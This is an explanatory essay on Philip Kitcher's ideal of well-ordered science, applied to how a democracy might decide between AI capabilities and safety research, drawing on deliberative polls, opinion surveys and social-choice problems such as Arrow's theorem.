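# Well-ordered science and public control over AI research agendas

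## Who should decide what scientists study, and Kitcher's answer

Well-ordered science is an ideal for how a democracy should direct its research, set out by the philosopher Philip Kitcher in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He holds that a society's science goes well when it pursues the research that informed, mutually respectful representatives of the public would choose. The ideal also covers which methods scientists may use and how others use their results, but most of the argument about it concerns the research agenda, meaning the projects a society pursues and the resources it gives to each. No society can pursue every project, so whoever hands out the money, posts and equipment settles the agenda, whether or not they see themselves as doing so.

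Artificial intelligence (AI) research is a clear example of this choice. A fixed amount of talent, money and computing power can go to capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to safety research, which aims to make them behave as intended and to detect or limit harm when they do not. A team might train a model on thousands of programming problems so that it can finish longer pieces of software without help. Or it might use the same computing time to build a test for whether a model behaves differently when its input suggests that nobody is checking its work. Most of the people who will live with the consequences have no part in deciding how to divide the resources. Kitcher's own examples come largely from biomedicine, but the problem has the same structure.

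### Why "science seeks truth" settles no agenda

In *What Kinds of Science Should Be Done?*, Kitcher argues that the goal of seeking truth can't settle what scientists should study, because there are far too many truths. One could state infinitely many truths about any room over the course of an hour, and virtually none would be worth knowing. He borrows Lewis Carroll's point that the only complete map would be the terrain itself. The same problem arises in AI. A large model contains billions of adjustable numbers, and there is a truth about the last decimal place of each, but hardly anyone wants to know these truths individually.

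Scientists look for significant truth, and Kitcher holds that significance depends on people. Some truths matter because they answer questions people are curious about, others because they help with practical needs. The rival view is that certain laws of nature are important whether or not anyone cares about them. Kitcher traces this idea to Copernicus, Kepler and Newton, who thought they were recovering the rules by which God made the world. Without the theology, he argues, the remaining reason to value general truths is that one of them can answer many questions at once. Even a physicist's "theory of everything" would explain little about genetics or economics.

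Kitcher has a second argument, which does not depend on the first. Even if some truths are more fundamental than others, it does not follow that research into them should come before the urgent problems of people who are badly off. He also does not want to count practical results alone, because he regards the satisfaction of curiosity as good in itself. Any research agenda therefore has to weigh different kinds of good, the interests of different groups, and gains soon against gains later.

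A finding about which training method makes a model better at programming is as true as a finding about which test catches a misbehaving model, so a preference for one kind of AI research over the other must rest on something other than truth. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, rejects Kitcher's ideal but accepts this point. Even someone who thinks the present agenda is as good as any other needs a standard for judging it. Keren cites critics who have argued that only a tenth of the money for health research goes to the diseases that cause nine-tenths of humanity's disease burden. Condemning or defending that split requires some idea of what the research is for.

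### Bush and Polanyi: leave it to the scientists

Two earlier answers still shape the debate, and both leave the choice of topics largely to scientists. The first came from Vannevar Bush, who directed the United States Office of Scientific Research and Development during the Second World War. In November 1944, President Roosevelt asked him how the government might support science in peacetime. In *Science—the Endless Frontier*, Bush (1945) replied that it should pay for basic research, which he defined as research "performed without thought of practical ends". He reasoned that new products, medicines and weapons draw on general knowledge of nature. Industry and government departments were under pressure for quick results, so they mostly applied this knowledge and added little to it. Universities and research institutes did add to it, but they lacked the funds to meet the growing demand, so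 he wanted public money to make up the difference. Bush granted that nobody could say in advance which projects would prove useful, though he was sure some would.

Bush listed five principles for the new agency. The one he called "of the utmost importance" leaves control of policy, staff, method and scope to the institutions that do the research. Another makes the agency answer to the President and Congress. The President would choose about nine people to lead the agency, based on their interest in its purposes and their ability to promote them, and they would represent no special interest. Elected politicians would thus set the budget and check how it was spent, while scientists chose the questions. Bush did not apply this division everywhere. He wanted active government support for fields where the public interest was acute and private money was scarce, such as military problems, agriculture,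 housing and public health.

Congress created the National Science Foundation five years later, but it departed somewhat from Bush's plan and gave the President the power to appoint the director. Bush's general outlook had more influence than the plan itself. A writer in The Nation says that American policy since the war "has generally left the governance of science to the scientists".

Kitcher objects that Bush never said what the money was ultimately meant to achieve. Bush named security, health, jobs, a higher standard of living and "cultural progress", but did not explain how to trade one against another. Kitcher thinks this vagueness was politically useful because it let leading scientists win support for whatever they found most interesting. The objection also applies to AI, since Bush's list doesn't help a funder choose between research that creates jobs and research that protects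 security.

Michael Polanyi, formerly professor of physical chemistry at Manchester, went further in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He compared science to a giant jigsaw puzzle that many helpers must finish quickly. If each helper works alone on a share of the pieces, few will fit. If one person directs all the others, the group can do no better than that person. The helpers do best when they work in sight of one another, so that each can see what becomes possible whenever a piece is added. Scientists, he argued, coordinate in this way by reading each other's published results. They also maintain common standards, because each can judge work close to their own, and these overlapping judgements extend across the whole of science. Polanyi respected the wish to guide research towards public welfare but called the aim "impossible and indeed nonsensical", because science advances by steps that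 nobody can foresee.

Polanyi's evidence includes an episode in which he took part. In 1945 the committee that advised on British university grants asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects, so that universities could fill the gaps. The Society's committees drew up lists, and a year later a circular letter recommended seven new schools of research, including one in analytic chemistry. Polanyi held a chair in chemistry at Manchester, but nobody there ever mentioned the recommendation to him. He took the affair as proof that a central authority cannot improve on what scientists do on their own initiative. The episode is weak evidence for that, because it shows only that a letter failed to influence the universities, not what a body with its own budget might have done.

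Two features of Polanyi's argument limit what it can settle about AI. He expressly set aside work in industrial and governmental laboratories, and a good deal of AI research takes place in companies. His jigsaw analogy also assumes that everyone wants to finish the same picture. Polanyi judged contributions by their plausibility, scientific value and originality, none of which measures how a discovery affects people outside the laboratory. Researchers who coordinated perfectly by these criteria might advance AI capabilities very fast, but their coordination would not settle whether they should, because that depends on which goals research ought to pursue.

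### Four ways to set an agenda

Kitcher sorts the possible arrangements into four. The AI examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from him.

| Arrangement | Who sets the agenda | What it might look like in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Internal elitism | Scientists alone | AI researchers divide the available computing power among themselves |
| External elitism | Scientists together with those who pay them | Researchers settle the split with investors or a ministry |
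| Vulgar democracy | The public, on its present and uninformed preferences | A majority vote, with no preparation, on what AI research should do |
| Enlightened democracy | A group that hears all widespread viewpoints and learns from scientists | A representative panel studies the options with researchers and then decides |

Kitcher thinks vulgar democracy is a very bad ideal. People's preferences often rest on impulse or ignorance, so they don't reliably reflect even those people's own good. An agenda built on such preferences would favor quick benefits and a few fashionable topics, and neglect questions whose importance takes some explaining. He calls the result a "tyranny of the ignorant", which is a harsh name for a problem that affects clever and public-spirited people too. Someone who has never heard that an AI system might pass its tests and then behave badly in use cannot want research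 into that problem.

His alternative starts from a family with a free evening. They could vote at once on what to do. Instead they explain what each would like and how strongly, learn more about the options, and drop whatever one of them would hate. The plan they reach reflects their wishes better than the first vote would have done. What is wrong with vulgar democracy, on this account, is the state in which people cast their votes. (Kitcher is not quite consistent here. He first defines vulgar democracy by a majority vote, and later as decision by a group that represents some of society's interests and takes expert advice. His complaint about ignorance tells much less against the second version.)

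Kitcher finds elitism harder to dismiss. By his account, many rich democracies practise external elitism, and groups of scientists constantly struggle to turn it into internal elitism. A reviewer of the book in American Scientist admitted to being an "unreconstructed internal elitist, yielding reluctantly to external elitism when I need more funding". Defenders of elitism say that funders must please the public anyway, so the public needs no direct say. Kitcher answers that funders respond at best to what people want before they know the options, and that they can profitably ignore a small minority spread thinly across the country. Defenders also say that public involvement would drive away money and talent. He replies that brilliant people already spend careers on projects that companies and governments direct.

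The argument against enlightened democracy that Kitcher takes most seriously is a dilemma. Either the teaching and discussion would take impossibly long, or they would change few minds and enlightened democracy would revert to vulgar democracy. Kitcher admits that he cannot refute this. To do so, he would have to describe a working mechanism and show that it is better than elitism, and he says that the sociological knowledge needed to show this was not available. He asks only that nobody reject the idea before trying it, which leaves the superiority of enlightened democracy unproven. In his review *Science's Social Responsibility* (2002), Dale Jamieson criticizes the same weakness. He complains that Kitcher likes to reject two extremes and settle somewhere in between, without showing why that position is better than others nearby.

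### The imagined discussion

Kitcher defines a good agenda by describing an imaginary meeting of ideal deliberators who together represent every viewpoint in the society. They first learn what research could do and why it might matter, which turns their raw preferences into tutored ones. They explain these tutored preferences to one another and adjust them to account for other people's needs. Next they draw up a common list of weighted goals. Disinterested experts then estimate what good and bad outcomes each line of research would produce and how likely each outcome is. An impartial arbitrator combines the goals and probabilities to identify the best agenda, or agendas, at each level of spending. Finally, the deliberators choose a level of spending and an agenda, by vote if they cannot agree. Throughout, moral limits exclude research that would violate anyone's rights.

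Kitcher relies on an imagined democratic procedure because he doubts that anyone can simply state which goals matter most. He knows of no convincing objective way to add up the welfare of different people, and he thinks each person sees only part of what research offers and of what others need. So he starts from individual preferences and takes democratic ideals for granted. Keren thinks he assumes those ideals too quickly. Kitcher himself denies that truth alone should set the goals of science, even though everyone may value truth. By the same reasoning, everyone may value democracy without accepting that a democratic procedure, let alone an imaginary one, should set those goals.

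### A standard, not a method

The discussion Kitcher describes defines the result a society should aim for. He does not ask anyone to hold the discussion, and he warns that trying to stage it across a whole population would probably be "an extraordinarily bad idea", because real people argue imperfectly and their time is valuable. Which institutions would come close to that result is a separate question, which he leaves mostly to social scientists.

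Larroulet Philippi (2019), in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, contrasts Kitcher's ideal with a fair election. In an election, the procedure itself is the ideal, and whoever wins should govern. Kitcher's ideal requires only the right answer, however it is reached. A funding agency run entirely by AI researchers would meet the standard if it divided money between capabilities and safety as the ideal deliberators would, while a citizens' panel that met for a year in perfect good faith would fail if its division differed from theirs.

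Some critics find this an odd sort of democracy. In a review of Kitcher's later book *Science in a Democratic Society*, Matthew Brown observes that Kitcher seems willing to let elites rule so long as they get roughly the right results. Brown thinks the philosopher John Dewey, whom Kitcher claims to follow, would have preferred real public engagement even where its results strayed from the ideal. Keren adds that several of the usual arguments for democracy do not apply to a procedure that nobody carries out. For example, taking part in public decisions may improve citizens, but they cannot get this benefit from a discussion that is only imagined.

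Kitcher defends his ideal, as Larroulet Philippi reports, by arguing that without some idea of the destination, attempts at reform are "leaps in the dark". The economist Amartya Sen had already disputed this kind of claim about ideals in general. Sen argues that we can tell that less discrimination against women makes a society more just without first picturing a perfectly just one. The same seems true of research, at least in clear cases. If a society spent nothing on detecting failures in systems that millions of people used, few would need an ideal agenda to see room for improvement. An ideal is more useful for deciding whether safety should get a tenth of the budget or half, provided that anyone can work out what the ideal implies.

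### What the public has to know

In Kitcher's procedure, citizens say what they want and how much they want it, and experts say how likely each project is to deliver it. The obvious objection to public control of research is that the public cannot judge what research would yield. As it stands, this objection does not apply to Kitcher's proposal. Most citizens have no idea whether a new training method will work or whether a proposed safety test would catch the failures it targets, but he never asks them to judge such things. As Brown notes, Kitcher's later work calls for deference to scientists on scientific questions while holding that nobody is an expert on values. A citizen who cannot follow a machine-learning paper can still say how much she values faster medical progress and how much risk she would accept to get it.

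The objection is more troubling when applied to other parts of Kitcher's procedure. Experts may not be able to estimate yields either, which would leave the arbitrator with nothing reliable to combine with the public's goals. Or some experts may be able to, but citizens cannot tell which ones to trust. The goals, which are supposed to be the citizens' own contribution, also depend on experts. How much a person wants safety research depends on how likely she thinks AI systems are to go badly wrong, and on whether she believes research could do anything about it. Under Kitcher's procedure, she learns about both from experts before she ranks any goals.

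## Informing citizens before they state what they want from AI research

Kitcher's procedure begins with raw preferences, and pollsters have collected plenty of raw opinion about AI. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed 2,140 US adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Sixty-four percent said AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, and 8% said too slowly. Another 27% thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said development was too fast.

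Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, almost the same share as in the AP-NORC survey. Only 19% called the pace about right, and 2% called it too slow. The other 16% said they were not sure, an answer that does not appear in the published AP-NORC figures. Some people who tell a pollster that AI is moving at the right speed may therefore have no view, though opinion could also have changed in the seven months between the surveys.

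Answers to questions about hopes and fears lean the same way. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Fifty-two percent were more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, and 37% equally concerned and excited. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 42% expected AI to affect the country badly over the next decade and 17% expected it to do good. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) researchers surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and described opinion as mixed, since respondents saw both risks and benefits.

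A research funder can't work out what to do from any of these answers. Three people might all say "too fast" and want different things. One works in a call center and wants companies to stop automating her job, so she might cut one kind of capabilities research. Another fears that people will lose control of AI systems and would raise total spending, because he wants far more safety research but doesn't mind if capabilities research carries on. The third has never thought about research and is complaining about a product already on sale, the chatbots in his children's school.

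AP-NORC came closer to a list of goals when it asked how important various aims should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Roughly half said so about promoting technological innovation. The question concerned policy in general, not research funding, and respondents could call every aim important without having to choose between them. A funder can learn from the figures that human control matters to more people than innovation does, but not how much innovation they would give up for it or whether they think research could provide it.

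### Linking technical questions to human concerns

Kitcher's teaching tool is the significance graph, a diagram that links a technical question to the curiosity or practical need that makes it worth asking. His example is Dolly, the cloned sheep. *Epistemic Standards for Participatory Technology Assessment* (Durán and Pirtle, 2020) describes one line in the graph that leads from Dolly to better livestock and so to relieving food shortages. Another leads to the question of how cells come to differ from one another, which people may want answered for its own sake.

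In *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, Kitcher has each deliberator consider how possible research bears on goals she already holds. The teaching can therefore show people new ways to reach their deepest aims without changing those aims. Early in the twentieth century, the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan put off studying human medical genetics and worked on fruit flies instead. A taxpayer who wanted cures would have seen little reason to fund him. She could have seen the connection on a graph linking fruit fly research to the general rules of inheritance, and those rules to human disease.

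The table below gives an example of a small graph for AI, with one safety question and one capabilities question. The example does not come from Kitcher.

| Technical question | What an answer could lead to | Why people might care |
|---|---|---|
| Can researchers read a model's goals from its internal workings? (safety) | A way to spot a model that behaves well only during tests | Keeping AI under human control |
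| | An account of why a model turned down a loan application | Fair treatment and a chance to appeal |
| | An explanation of how training gives rise to goals | Curiosity about minds |
| Can a model run a months-long laboratory project without help? (capabilities) | A faster search for new medicines | Health |
| | Cheaper expert work | Lower prices for some people, lost jobs for others |
| | An explanation of what long-range planning requires | Curiosity about intelligence |

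A fuller diagram of AI research would also show how safety and capabilities research can contribute to each other. A tool that shows engineers where a model loses track of its plan could help them build one that follows its plan. A model that can run long projects could also carry out safety experiments. A citizen who wanted "less AI" would have to decide which of these connections she objected to.

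The graph gives no probabilities, costs or dates, so a line for a remote possibility looks the same as one for a near certainty. Kitcher leaves probabilities to experts at a later stage, but citizens already need a rough idea of them to say how much they want each outcome.

Kitcher warns against judging this kind of public education by whether it wins support for researchers' projects. He points out that when scientists fail to get money for a favorite project, ignorance may not be the cause, because citizens who understood the project perfectly might still turn it down.

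### The atlas and the index

Kitcher wants such graphs for all of science. He noticed that when well-informed people discuss research priorities, each speaker steers the conversation towards a different subject, from global warming to nanotechnology, and nobody has a way to rank them. He proposes an institution that would draw and constantly revise an "atlas of scientific significance". Policymakers could use it to compare opportunities across every field, and would be less swayed by the most recent advocate they heard.

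A second institution would compile an index of human needs by asking people, especially those who currently go unheard. Kitcher supports this with a story he heard from Gordon Conway, whose field workers were surprised to find that African herders wanted vaccines for their animals more than for their children. The herders explained that if the goats died, everyone would starve. An AI safety researcher could make a similarly reasonable mistake by assuming that loss of control is the public's overriding worry about AI, when about as many AP-NORC respondents wanted the government to protect workers.

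The two institutions would have to work together. People can describe their needs more usefully once they know what research might offer, and whoever draws the atlas must know what people need to decide what is worth including. In AI this might take several rounds. Call-center workers might first say that they fear losing their jobs, then learn that some researchers study how to design systems that assist staff without replacing them. They could then say whether they want more of that research. Kitcher accepts that the two institutions together would still fall short of his ideal. They would set out opportunities and needs without weighing one need against another, and he doubts how far anyone's preferences can be tutored.

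### How much engineering a citizen needs

Kitcher never says how to tell when a person has learned enough. Durán and Pirtle try to supply a standard for public forums on technology. They propose that organizers teach citizens how a question came to matter, scientifically and socially, and leave out most of the technical detail. In their view, a participant has learned enough when she feels able to deliberate and can explain her position to others. She can ask for more facts if she wants them.

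Durán and Pirtle tested the standard on a forum that the US space agency NASA held in 2014 with ECAST, a network that organizes citizen assessments of technology. Pirtle had worked on the project for NASA. The organizers offered 183 places, in Arizona and in Boston, to people who together matched the population of each state. For an hour at the end of the day, small groups discussed three ways to explore Mars: keeping a crew in orbit while robots worked on the ground, landing people for a short visit, or founding a permanent settlement. Durán and Pirtle read transcripts from some of the groups and classified each debate by whether it concerned facts, values or both.

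The study of the forum emphasizes how much of the talk concerned values, but of the 45 debates it lists, eighteen were about facts alone, fifteen about values alone and twelve about both. The groups reached a decision in only four. In one exchange about money, a participant guessed that NASA had calculated the cost of the mission and was too ashamed to reveal it. A cost figure in the briefing would have settled the matter. The forum is only a partial test of the proposal, because its organizers gave participants little of the history that Durán and Pirtle recommend. But it suggests that people who discuss what a project is for soon want to know whether it would work and what it would cost.

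In AI, it is hard to explain why a question matters without explaining how the engineering works. The safety question in the table, for example, matters because a model's behavior comes out of training, and its developers may not know what goals it has learned to pursue. A history of the question would make no sense without that fact about engineering. A person who thinks programmers write a model's goals into it line by line will see no reason to pay anyone to look for them. Citizens therefore need to know roughly what training is, though not the mathematics behind it.

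### What briefing and discussion do to people's views

People who use AI tend to think better of it. In a March poll, YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative. Among those who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves, the share was 62%. Becoming familiar with AI may improve people's opinion of it, or people who are wary of it may avoid using it. To separate these explanations, researchers have to inform some people about AI and compare them with others they don't inform.

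Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses a method called Deliberative Polling. A representative sample answers a survey, studies briefing materials, discusses proposals in small groups, questions a panel of competing experts and then answers the survey again. A control group answers both surveys and does nothing in between. In November 2025 the lab and the technology company Meta used this method with 319 Americans, who considered AI wearables, mainly glasses that can process and record what the wearer sees. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published these results among others:

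| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI has positive impacts on my life | 38.2% | 47.2% |
| Opposes glasses that always process the surroundings and decide for themselves when to record | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| Wants to control when the glasses process and record | 72.5% | 85.5% |
| Wants no rules on using the glasses in public | 35.8% | 24.3% |
| Correctly describes "frontier AI" | 51.2% | 78.7% |
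| Knows how AI models learn | 40.0% | 47.2% |
| Knows what data language models use | 12.0% | 13.4% |

Participants became more positive about AI in general and stricter about how the glasses should work. No majority for or against any proposal about the glasses reversed, and much of the change came from people who had not yet taken a position. For example, opposition to always-on recording rose by 18 points, while support fell by only about two. The rest of the rise matches a fall in the number of participants who were neutral or had no opinion.

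These figures bear on the skeptics' dilemma, that teaching would either take too long or change few minds. A single event moved several answers by more than ten points, so the worry about changing few minds seems too pessimistic, at least for questions about consumer gadgets. But after the briefing, fewer than half of the participants could say how models learn, which people need to know to see the point of the safety question in the earlier table. Over the same period, the share with no opinion on always-on glasses fell from 13.3% to 3.9%, so people became readier to judge without understanding much more about how AI works. The forum did well by the standard Durán and Pirtle propose, a participant's own sense of readiness, but much less well by one that includes knowing what training is.

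It is harder to say how much of the change the forum itself caused. The lab recruited a control group, but its report compares that group with the participants only before the event. Opinion about AI also changes without any briefing. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, the share of US adults who told Bentley University and Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year. Forum participants became more positive about AI, so this trend probably does not explain their change.

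In the forums that Meta and Stanford have held since 2023, all ten national samples rated AI's impact on their lives more highly afterwards. The increases ranged from 1.1 points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. The 2024 round involved nearly 900 people in five countries, and *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), from Stanford's CDDRL, records a control group of 1,033. According to CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, participants became more convinced that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, save companies time and help people to be creative, but less convinced that AI would relieve loneliness.

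Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues, whose work appears on CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page, found a similar result in a deliberative poll with a control group and surveys before and after. Participants were more supportive of concrete uses of AI in decision-making once they knew more about them. However, dropout can distort such results. In a national deliberation that Serban describes in *Deliberating AI in India*, 271 of the 570 people in the treatment and control groups completed the final survey. If people who disliked AI were more likely to drop out, the remaining participants would view AI more favorably than the public they were meant to represent.

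In all these exercises, people judged products, uses and rules. A person who wants an off switch on her glasses has expressed a goal that research could serve, but she has not said how much medical progress she would delay to get a better switch. The experiments show that a briefing can change what people want from AI, but they don't show whether it would change people's choice between two kinds of research that have not yet produced anything tangible.

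### Teachers with something to gain

Citizens have to learn about research from people who know it well, and many of those people earn their living from it. Kitcher's example is the project to map the human genome. Its champions told Congress about coming medical breakthroughs, and the public heard that cures were near. Most of the scientists, he writes, cared more about long-term questions in biology, and the first practical result would be many genetic tests for conditions that doctors could do little about. Kitcher thinks citizens might well have supported the project even if they had known all this, but he still calls the episode a case of "false consciousness". Support won by a promise of quick cures pressures scientists to produce them and distracts from problems such as discrimination against people with bad test results.

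The same temptation exists on both sides of AI research. A company that sells models gains if citizens think first of new medicines, while a safety researcher gains if they think first of disaster, since her next grant may depend on it. Kitcher disqualifies experts with a personal stake from estimating probabilities, but he gives no matching rule for the teaching stage.

Companies have helped to organize several of the deliberations on AI. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in a forum that Stanford ran with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. In CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the organizers had promised that the forum would "improve product market fit" by showing companies what users want. That is a sensible goal for a company, but it differs from finding out what research the public would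 choose. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants were cautious about using agents for medical and financial tasks but became more open to it if they could approve each action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) draws much the same conclusion, so there is no sign that the company distorted the findings, though it did influence the choice of subject.

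Organizers usually guard against slanted briefings with outside review and rival experts. For the forum on agents, academics and non-profit groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy, and some of them also answered participants' questions. These safeguards have a decent but incomplete record. After the forum on glasses, 87% of participants called the event valuable, and most thought the discussion platform tried to make sure that they considered opposing arguments, but a fifth agreed that it "sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions". Participants are poor judges of bias, because someone who has absorbed a slanted briefing may not notice the slant. A better check would be to randomly assign groups to briefings from different sources, such as an AI company and its critics, and measure how much the groups' views differ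 afterwards.

Finding teachers whom everyone accepts would also be difficult. Only 27% of adults in the Bentley-Gallup poll trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, and 39% in the AP-NORC survey trusted neither main party to handle AI well. The Wisconsin researchers found that Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. A panel of teachers with openly opposed interests may be easier to assemble than a neutral one.

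### Who chooses the options

A briefing can be accurate in every sentence and still steer its readers by what it puts up for discussion. Participants in the forum on glasses considered how the devices should record and who should make the rules for them. The proposals on those two subjects did not include moving companies' engineers to other projects. Such an omission would matter a great deal for a research agenda, because the purpose of consulting citizens is to choose between projects.

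The NASA organizers let participants suggest ideas beyond those in the briefing, but most of the debates that Durán and Pirtle list concern strategies the organizers had put forward, as tends to happen when people have only an hour to talk.

Even an honest, impartial briefing would reflect past decisions about what to research. Kitcher illustrates this with contraception. Suppose that men had wanted a pill for women, that women had wanted one for men, and that researchers followed the men's wishes. Years later the female pill would be better developed, and a male pill would cost more or have worse side effects, so even women who would have preferred a male pill might now choose the female one. Kitcher presents this as a possibility, not as history, and calls the mechanism the "Nonrepresentational Ratchet". Something similar could happen in AI if most money and talent went to capabilities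 research for many years, giving it better tools, more trained staff and clearer measures of progress. A briefing that accurately described each project's current prospects would then make capabilities research look like the better investment, partly because nobody had consulted the public earlier.

Kitcher's atlas would be more helpful if it also covered questions that hardly anyone pursues. It could show what a neglected line of research might achieve after several years of steady funding, as well as what it could do next year. But these estimates would be even less certain than those for established research, and its compilers would still have to decide which of the many neglected questions to include.

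### A subject that changes during the lesson

Meta's 2023 forum dealt with chatbots. By October 2024 its organizers had moved on to agents, and a year later they had added wearables. The full report on the November 2025 glasses forum came out in June 2026. Tutored preferences and the briefing they rest on can go out of date in that time.

The laws that citizens discuss can also change. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, held in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's AI law, which covers systems that help to make decisions about people. The control groups had 273 and 67 people. By March 2026, a state task force had produced its own recommendations on the law, as Birkeland (2026) reports in *AI policy group makes recommendations*. Lawmakers had meanwhile moved its enforcement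 from February to the end of June, according to Government Technology. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* complains more broadly that companies are already deploying agents while the public debates how much freedom to give them, so in practice the companies decide first.

One way to keep the briefing current is to repeat the exercise, as Stanford has done, with a second industry-wide forum planned for 2026. But each new round has covered a new subject, so it is difficult to tell whether informed opinion has shifted or the organizers have asked about something else.

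Organizers could also ask about goals that outlast particular products. The forum on glasses offers a little evidence that such goals hold steady. Participants reconsidered the same proposals, assuming that ten years had passed and most people wore the devices. After deliberation, 82.6% still wanted to control what the glasses processed and recorded, compared with 85.5% when they thought about the present. Participants only imagined a decade of change and did not live through it, but a preference for human control does seem likely to last longer than an opinion about a particular model.

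AI systems could also speed up teaching by doing some of it. The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned more than 4,000 Americans to discuss a topic from earlier deliberative polls with one of six leading AI models, while a control group chatted with a model about travel. Participants who discussed the polling topics changed their views more than the control group did, and the changes tended to resemble those that human deliberation had produced. A method like this could reach millions of people within days of a new result. But it also worsens the problem of teachers having a stake in the outcome, because the companies that build the models would be supplying the tutor for a public decision about their own research.

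## Agreeing on a list of goals, and whether the imagined result can be known

Two people can understand AI research equally well and still want different things from it. One might have a disease that no drug can treat and hope for a cure, while the other sorts parcels in a warehouse and worries about her wages. The second step of Kitcher's procedure combines such wishes into a single weighted list. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, the deliberators expect to deal with one another for a long time and know that nobody will simply give up her wishes for someone else's. So after explaining their tutored preferences and adjusting them to one another's needs, they aim for a list that leaves no one badly underrepresented.

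In *Organizing Inquiry*, an earlier chapter of the same book, Kitcher considers using a formula instead of discussion to choose the research agenda. The formula would give each person's life an objective value, add up the values across the population and subtract something for inequality. The best agenda would be the one with the highest expected score. He gives up on the formula because he cannot see how to say what is good for a person without asking what that person prefers on reflection.

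The drawback is that a society might agree on a list of goals that is fair to all its members but still mistaken. Kitcher accepts this and says that, if there are objective values, such a society has well-ordered science only in a weak sense, but is doing as well as anyone could expect given what it understands.

### From many lists to one

The deliberators may agree completely, partly or not at all, and Kitcher has a rule for each case.

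| What the deliberators find | How they settle on a list |
|---|---|
| Everyone writes the same list with the same weights | They adopt it |
| Their lists differ, but there is exactly one that everyone accepts as fair | They adopt it, even if it is nobody's favorite |
| Their lists differ, and there are several that everyone accepts as fair | They vote among those |
| There is no list that everyone accepts as fair | They vote among all the lists that at least one of them accepts as fair |

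An invented example shows how this might work for AI. Three deliberators each divide 100 points among four outcomes.

| Outcome | Patient | Warehouse worker | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cures for diseases | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Higher incomes | 15 | 45 | 15 |
| Privacy | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Avoiding a catastrophe | 25 | 25 | 45 |

Suppose the patient accepts as fair any list that gives cures at least 30 points. The worker wants at least 25 for incomes, and the parent at least 30 for avoiding a catastrophe. These demands come to 85 points, so many lists meet them all, and the three vote among those. If each insisted on 35 points for her main concern, the demands would come to 105 and no list could meet them all. The three would then vote on a wider set, which includes lists that two of them consider unfair. A minority would then have little protection except that the others have listened to it.

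They could average the points instead, but that assumes a point means as much to one person as to another, and Kitcher doubts that anyone knows how to add up different people's welfare.

Voting has a problem of its own. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one can satisfy a handful of conditions that all seem reasonable. The best-known symptom is a cycle. Suppose the three deliberators are choosing between a list that favors cures, one that favors incomes and one that favors avoiding a catastrophe:

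- The patient ranks them cures, incomes, catastrophe.
- The worker ranks them incomes, catastrophe, cures.
- The parent ranks them catastrophe, cures, incomes.

Two of the three prefer the cures list to the incomes list, two prefer the incomes list to the catastrophe list, and two prefer the catastrophe list to the cures list. So whichever list they adopt, a majority would prefer a different one.

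In a footnote, Kitcher admits that Arrow's theorem may apply to his procedure. He hopes this is a problem only in "sufficiently recherché situations". That seems optimistic for AI, since three groups of similar size with different priorities are easy to imagine. Discussion before the vote might bring them closer together. If it doesn't, there may be no single list that counts as the public's choice, because the winner will depend on the voting rule or the order of the votes.

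In *Science and Informed, Counterfactual, Democratic Consent*, Keren points to another difficulty, the discursive dilemma. Three people can each hold consistent views while the majority's views contradict one another. The table illustrates his abstract pattern with claims about AI.

| | AI could soon cause a catastrophe | If it could, safety research should get more money | Safety research should get more money |
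|---|---|---|---|
| First citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second citizen | Yes | No | No |
| Third citizen | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A funder who follows the majority's verdict in the last column goes against the majority's reasons in the other two columns. Kitcher's deliberators may vote on goals and then, at the end, on an agenda, so they could contradict themselves in much the same way.

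### Why "safety" and "capabilities" are not on the list

The deliberators rank outcomes, whereas capabilities research and safety research are both means, and the same outcome can depend on either. More capable models might speed up the search for a cure, but hospitals may not use a model until safety researchers can tell when it is wrong. Some cures will come from medical research that doesn't involve AI. Safety research might help to avoid a catastrophe, and so might slower progress in capabilities. A citizen who says she is "for safety" has named a means, and she might stop supporting safety research if she learned that it was unlikely to work.

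Curiosity is a partial exception. Some people want to know how intelligence works whether or not the knowledge is useful, and Kitcher counts that as a legitimate goal. For them, understanding belongs on the list of goals along with cures and incomes.

The entries also have to be more exact than in the example. "Cures" could mean cures for one rare disease or for most cancers, and "catastrophe" could mean a week without electricity or the end of humanity. Until the deliberators say which they mean, nobody can use their weights to compare projects.

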